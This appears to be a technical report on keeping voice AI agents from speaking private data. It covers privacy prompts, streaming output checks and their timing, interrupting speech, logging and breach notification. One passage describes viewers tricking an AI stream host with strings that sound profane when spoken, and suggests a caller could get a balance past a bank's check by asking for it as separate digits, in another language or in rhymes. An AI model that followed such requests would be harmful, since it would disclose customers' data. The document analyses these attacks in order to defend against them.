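Asking about privacy is the easiest measure to add. The agent should authenticate the caller first, then ask "Is this a good time to hear private information?" and wait for an answer, however long that takes. The question itself should not reveal the private information. If the caller says no, the agent can offer to ring back at a particular time, which would also have helped the London patients who never knew when the doctor would call. But a later call may be no more private for someone in a crowded hostel, so the agent also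 needs to offer an in-person appointment or another channel.

Yes-or-no questions let callers answer without saying anything private, but the agent may reveal the private fact by asking the question. "Do you want to discuss your HIV test?" is safe only on an earpiece. "Would you like the result now?" reveals less on a loudspeaker. Several of the cascades tested by Bogavelli and colleagues also tended to go silent after short answers. Letting callers press a key for yes or no would avoid these silences for those who can use the keys.

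An agent can withhold amounts with little inconvenience to the caller and still answer aloud. If a caller asks whether a payment has arrived, the agent can say "Yes, it arrived on Tuesday. Would you like to hear the amount?" A caller on a bus can decline, and a blind caller at home can have the full figure read out. The agent could handle a list of transactions the same way, giving the number of payments before naming any shops. This approach suits a diagnosis less well, because someone who overhears even "Would you like to hear the result?" may learn that there was a test.

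A text message or secure app is the best option for a sighted caller in a public place, but it should not be the only one. Some blind callers use screen readers comfortably, while others phone because the app does not work for them. The organisation could let customers choose a channel when they are somewhere safe and save the choice in their record. The agent could then use that channel without asking aloud. Changing the choice should require strong authentication.

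## Measurements of whether speech can be stopped in time

An output check, which blocks a reply before anyone hears it, is the last chance to stop an agent from disclosing a private fact. Published timings are encouraging because software usually writes a reply much faster than a voice can speak it. But they come from tests on harmful content, such as instructions for crimes, which a check can recognise more easily than an account balance given to the wrong person.

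### What cannot be undone

A bank can inspect a chat reply before displaying it, and can sometimes delete a displayed message before the customer reads it. But once someone has heard a voice agent say that the balance is "four thousand two hundred dollars," the bank cannot undo the disclosure.

Text can still do more lasting damage. A reader can copy, screenshot or forward a message, and it stays in the chat history until someone deletes it, whereas speech leaves no record unless someone records it. Someone who overhears a ten-digit account number on a bus will probably forget it, but they would probably remember a neighbour's diagnosis. Phone agents often carry both risks, because they say the information aloud and also store a recording or transcript.

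Many chatbots display words as the model writes them, so they face a similar problem. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between holding the reply back until a check finishes and showing words that the software may later have to block. On a phone call, holding the reply back leaves the caller waiting in silence.

### From text to sound

In a cascade, the language model writes text, synthesis software turns it into audio, the audio waits in a buffer, and the phone line plays it.

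A language model usually generates text much faster than a voice speaks it. Kavumba and colleagues compared the speed of their checks with the writing speed of two versions of the Llama 3 model. Their ratios imply that the smaller version takes about 10 milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word) and the larger about 100. A voice speaking 150 words a minute takes 400 milliseconds per word. Speech synthesis also adds a short delay at the start, which Chen (2026) measured at 210 milliseconds for the first sentence on a fast graphics processor in *Ottilie*, a paper about an AI host for live shopping broadcasts.

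Checking a sentence before synthesis is safest, because the program can delete it before any sound exists. After synthesis, the program can still empty the audio buffer. Once audio has entered the phone network, the program can only stop the audio that follows.

With a speech-to-speech model, the developer's program receives the audio and its transcript. Whether the transcript can be checked before the caller hears the words depends on the supplier.

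| Supplier | When the transcript of a reply arrives | What remains after an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In pieces during the reply, usually ahead of the voice | No final transcript of the interrupted reply |
| Google | Close to the matching audio, in no guaranteed order | The pieces already sent, which may include unheard words |
| Amazon | A preliminary version before the audio and a final one after it | A sentence-level transcript of what the model spoke |

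Amazon's order of events suits an output check best. According to AWS's *Event flow sequence*, a program using the Nova Sonic model receives preliminary text before the first audio, so it can hold the audio back while it checks the text. Because the text is preliminary, the audio may not match it exactly. Google's *Live API* reference says that the server generates content as quickly as possible and that developers may buffer it and play it at normal speed. A bank could hold the audio in that buffer until the transcript arrives.

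OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a ready-made output check that runs alongside the reply and cuts the agent off if it finds a problem. By default, it runs every 100 characters and again when the transcript is complete. "Your balance is four thousand two hundred dollars" has 49 characters, so if that is the whole reply, only the final check covers it. If the agent goes on to list recent payments, the first check comes after about 16 words, or 6.5 seconds of speech. The check can keep the agent from speaking the balance only if the transcript is far enough ahead of the audio. OpenAI says this is "often" the case, which is weak protection for a bank balance, though reasonable for a banned word.

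Developers can shorten the interval. They can also ask the real-time model for text only, as OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* explains, then check the text and pass it to separate speech synthesis software. The hybrid systems tested by Bogavelli and colleagues speak this way. This method restores the gap between when the text is written and when it is spoken, but the separate voice may not match the tone the model would have used.

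### How fast and how accurate the checks are

Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, a checker that predicts from a partial reply how harmful the finished reply is likely to be. To train it, they cut replies short, had four models write possible endings, and had another model score each completed reply for harm. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score, so it can flag "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instruction appears. A checker trained the same way on private data might flag "Your balance is" before the agent says the amount.

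The checkers that were timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. On 813 harmful replies, the largest StreamGuard model intervened in time in 92.6 percent of cases, too late in 2.5 percent, and not at all in 4.9 percent. It also flagged 4.5 percent of safe replies chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

"In time" here means by the end of the sentence where the harm begins. That standard is too loose for a system that speaks each word as soon as the model generates it, because the system will have spoken the amount before the sentence ends.

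Checks on single tokens also make mistakes because they run before the sentence is complete. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checker that blocks "how to overdose" at the last word, although the reply is about preventing overdoses. In the paper's tests, one small token-level checker wrongly blocked 28 percent of sensitive but safe replies. The paper's own system cut this to 7 percent by adding a second, slower check that predicts the rest of the reply and reasons about it. The system blocks the reply only if both checks flag it.

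The model keeps writing while the second check runs. This does little harm in a chat, but on a call the agent could say the private fact aloud before the check finishes. A voice agent with this design would have to hold the audio once the first check flags something. The caller would hear a pause only when something looked suspicious, which seems acceptable.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead. A buffer holds each sentence until the checker approves it, while the model writes the next one. After the first sentence, the user should rarely notice a wait. This suits speech particularly well, because if a sentence takes three seconds to say, the checker has that long to check the next one.

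SentGuard detected 90.5 percent of harmful replies within two sentences. GPT-5.5, a general model instructed to do the same job, was much slower. On one of the five test sets, it flagged 39 percent within two sentences, compared with 89 percent for SentGuard. When a voice agent reads out an account balance, the first sentence matters most. On the four test sets from other researchers, SentGuard flagged between 76 and 96 percent of harmful replies at the first sentence, although some of the rest may have started harmlessly.

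It also wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe replies. If a phone agent gave ten safe replies per call, a check with that error rate would wrongly block at least one of them on 54 percent of calls, assuming the errors were independent. The real rate could be lower, since some test replies were deliberately hard to judge. Still, a bank would need a far more accurate check, or one that runs only on replies that might contain account data.

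A check can also examine the sound itself. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines a detector for voices and noises with speech recognition and a text checker, then applies fixed rules to their results. Averaged over seven sets of recordings, AudioGuard was right 87.1 percent of the time and took 1.42 seconds per recording. Google's Gemini 3, prompted to judge the same recordings, was right 74.0 percent of the time and took 3.25 seconds. The speed comparison is rough because AudioGuard ran on the researchers' own hardware, while Gemini's time includes network delay. AudioGuard also had an advantage on the three sets that the researchers built around their own risk categories.

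The rules can apply only when a particular sound and particular content occur together, such as a child's voice and sexual material. A bank could write a similar rule that stops the agent from saying an amount when it has detected a second voice on the line. Kang and colleagues did not test a rule like this.

### Harmful content and private data

All four studies concern harmful content, not a company's records about its customers. A checker can usually recognise bomb instructions from the words alone, but the words "Your balance is four thousand two hundred dollars" don't show whether the agent is correctly answering the customer or disclosing the balance to an impostor. The checker also needs information about whether the caller has passed authentication, whose record the figure came from, and whether the customer has asked not to hear amounts aloud.

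Ordinary code can store all of that. It can also keep a list of every value the database has returned during the call and search each sentence for them before synthesis, which should take less time than any model-based check. The search would have to recognise "4,200", "forty-two hundred" and "just over four thousand" as the same figure.

Such a search would miss cases where the agent confirms a caller's guess with "yes", because the reply contains no private value. The check would have to cover the caller's question too. OpenAI warns that its transcript of the caller's latest words can arrive after the model has started replying, and that it is only a rough guide to what the caller said. Before authentication, a verification gate avoids these difficulties by withholding private data, such as a balance, from the agent.

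### A balance at 150 words a minute

Suppose an agent says "Your balance is four thousand two hundred dollars" at 150 words a minute, or 0.4 seconds per word. The first three words take 1.2 seconds and reveal nothing about the amount. By 2.0 seconds, the listener has heard "four thousand" and knows that the balance is between $4,000 and $5,000. The listener knows the full amount at 2.8 seconds, and the sentence ends at 3.2 seconds.

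The table shows how long the voice must wait for each check to block the balance in a hypothetical 40-word reply that begins with it. In this example, the model writes one word every 0.1 seconds, and the voice could start as soon as the model writes the first word. The token check takes 0.01 seconds and blocks the reply after two suspicious words in a row, as StreamGuard did in these tests. The checks on a sentence or a whole reply take an assumed 0.2 seconds.

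| What the check reads | When it can block the amount | Wait if nothing plays until checked | Wait if the voice starts at once and the check can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token | 0.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds | None |
| Each sentence | 0.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds | None, with 0.3 seconds to spare |
| The whole reply | 4.1 seconds | 4.1 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

In a cascade that synthesises one sentence at a time, the sentence check adds only the 0.2 seconds it takes to run, and the agent never speaks the amount if the check blocks it. This is probably the best arrangement for a bank.

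Starting the voice at once and relying on cutting it off is riskier. A spare 0.3 seconds is easily used up if the phone network has already received some of the audio or if the software fades the voice out instead of stopping it immediately. An audio check that took 1.42 seconds, like AudioGuard, would finish when the voice was partway through "four", even if the check started with the first sound.

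The speed of the model matters as much as the kind of check. At 0.01 seconds per word, the model would produce all 40 words in about 0.4 seconds, and even the check on the whole reply would finish at 0.6 seconds, before the agent began to say the amount.

An agent can also gain time by saying something harmless first. "Thank you for waiting, I'm just checking that for you" takes four seconds to say. If the agent plays it from a stored recording while the model writes its reply, the amount starts at 5.2 seconds instead of 1.2, which leaves time for any of the three checks. Chen used a similar method to cover a delay of about ten seconds. The shopping host kept talking while the model prepared a reply, then read the viewer's message aloud before answering. A bank's agent should not repeat the caller's question, because people nearby might hear it.

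### Strings that are harmless in writing

Chen runs the company that makes Ottilie, a host that broadcasts on the video site Twitch without a human operator. On the first night, several viewers noticed that Ottilie read their messages aloud and sent it strings that looked like nonsense but sounded profane when spoken. Chen later ran three of these messages through Twitch's own filter at its strictest settings. The filter stopped none of them, because it checks the written meaning.

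Chen added one filter for incoming messages and another for everything the host might say. The second covers the model's replies, stored fallback lines, viewers' messages and viewers' names. To catch words disguised with spaces or punctuation, it removes everything except letters before it searches. This caused false alarms for short words, such as blocking messages that contained "join", so the filter matches short words only when they appear as whole words. It also blocks requests to say something a given number of times, a form most of the traps shared.

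Viewers of this entertainment broadcast wanted profanity, but the same gap between spelling and sound could let private data past a bank's output check. A caller might ask the agent to read a balance as separate digits, in another language, or as words that rhyme with the numbers. The written reply would not contain "4,200", but the caller could work it out. A check that turns the synthesised audio back into text, as AudioGuard does, might catch the separate digits and the other language, but probably not the rhymes.

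A bank's check should also cover every source of speech, as Chen's does. A name field in a customer record, a stored voicemail message or an error message can reach the synthesiser without passing through the language model.

### Stopping in the middle of a sentence

An agent that stops after "Your balance is four thousand" has already disclosed most of what a thief or a suspicious relative wants to know. One word can disclose a medical result, as "positive" does in "You tested positive", even if the agent never names the disease. Word order therefore affects how much information stopping the agent can protect. A check has 3.2 seconds to run before the agent discloses the result in "The result of your test on Monday is negative", but no time in "Negative, that's your result".

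Both the software that produces the audio and the software that plays it have to stop. According to OpenAI's API reference, its server produces audio faster than real time, so the developer's program may hold several seconds that the caller has not yet heard. On phone connections, OpenAI's server manages the unplayed audio and discards it when the caller interrupts. With a WebSocket, a general-purpose internet connection, the developer's program has to stop playback itself. If it only cancels the reply on the server, the caller may still hear the rest of an account balance.

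The program may also have to stop actions already under way. After an interruption, Google's server can send a list of database requests or other actions to cancel, and Google says developers may try to reverse any that have already taken effect.

### Why a correction can confirm the secret

An agent can disclose more by apologising, as people usually do when they say too much. If it reads out a balance and then says "Sorry, I shouldn't have told you that", an impostor learns that the figure was genuine. If it says "Sorry, that was Ms Park's balance", the impostor also learns whose it was. An agent that corrects a wrong figure gives the impostor the right one.

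After stopping, the agent should use a sentence that neither confirms nor denies what it has said, such as "I can't continue with this request. I'll transfer you to a colleague." It should not claim that the figure was invented, because that would be a lie and a genuine customer might act on it. The program can use the same sentence for other interruptions, such as a database fault, so that hearing it does not prove the agent disclosed something.

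Sometimes a genuine customer hears someone else's data, as in the earlier example where a faulty cache gave Mr Kim Ms Park's balance. If the agent said nothing, Mr Kim would go on believing the money was his. The agent can say, "Please don't rely on the figure I just gave you. A colleague will check your account." This protects him without revealing whose figure he heard.

Meanwhile, the program should end the caller's access to the record. An impostor who has just heard a balance may use it a minute later to answer a security question, so the next agent or employee who takes a call about that account needs to see a warning.

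### What the log contains and what the caller heard

To judge the harm, an organisation has to know which words the caller heard, but the transcript can also include words the caller never heard. In *OpenAI Realtime How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer building a phone system noted that text keeps arriving even for audio that the program later discards. A log made from that text would include an account balance that the agent never spoke.

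The transcript can also contain fewer words than the user heard. OpenAI does not supply a shortened transcript when it cuts an interrupted reply, because it cannot match text and audio precisely. Another forum post, *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, reports that the text left after an interruption did not match what the user had heard. If the log has no text for the interrupted reply, the bank may overlook that the agent disclosed "four thousand".

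Amazon's final transcript is closer to what a bank needs. AWS's *output events* guide describes it as a sentence-level record of what the model spoke, including after an interruption. But a caller can interrupt mid-sentence, and this record may not show whether the amount came before or after the interruption.

The time of the cut is more useful. If the log records that the program cut the balance sentence after 2,000 milliseconds, then at 0.4 seconds per word the caller heard "Your balance is four thousand". The developer in the first forum post also had the phone service report when it had played each piece of audio. Those reports are better evidence than when the text arrived. In early versions of Chen's system, captions ran more than ten seconds ahead of the voice because the software released them when it created the audio. Chen fixed this by releasing each caption when the software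 sent the matching audio.

An organisation can answer most of these questions by recording the outgoing audio after the point where the program discards unplayed sound. OpenAI's toolkit for building voice agents does not keep audio in its conversation history unless the developer turns this on. That default helps protect privacy but removes the best evidence. A reasonable compromise is to delete audio from ordinary calls quickly but keep it under restricted access when the output check has intervened.

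None of these records shows who was listening. Playback reports show that the phone service played the sound, but they don't show whether the caller had put the phone down or switched on the loudspeaker.

### Telling the person affected

An organisation can use the record of what the agent said to help decide whether it must notify anyone. Under HIPAA, a US clinic assessing the risk from a disclosure must consider what the information was, who received it, whether they acquired it, and how far the clinic has reduced the risk. The clinic may have a good case that nobody acquired a diagnosis if the program stopped the reply before the agent spoke it, but if the wrong person heard it, the clinic can only ask them to keep it to themselves. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for telling the regulator leaves little time to reconstruct the call, so the system should automatically save the relevant audio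 and playback times when a check intervenes.

The notice should give the person the exact words spoken, the time of the call and anything the caller changed. A notice that says only "Someone may have accessed your information" is little help to a woman trying to work out whether her former husband now knows her address.

The organisation also has to choose a safe way to reach her. It should not use the number the suspicious call came from, or any phone number, email address or postal address that changed during or shortly before that call. Otherwise the notice could miss her, as SSA's letter missed the Nebraska beneficiary. Even a letter to the correct address could alert the caller if they live together. Staff can ring a number she gave well before the incident, authenticate her, and ask whether she can talk before explaining what happened.
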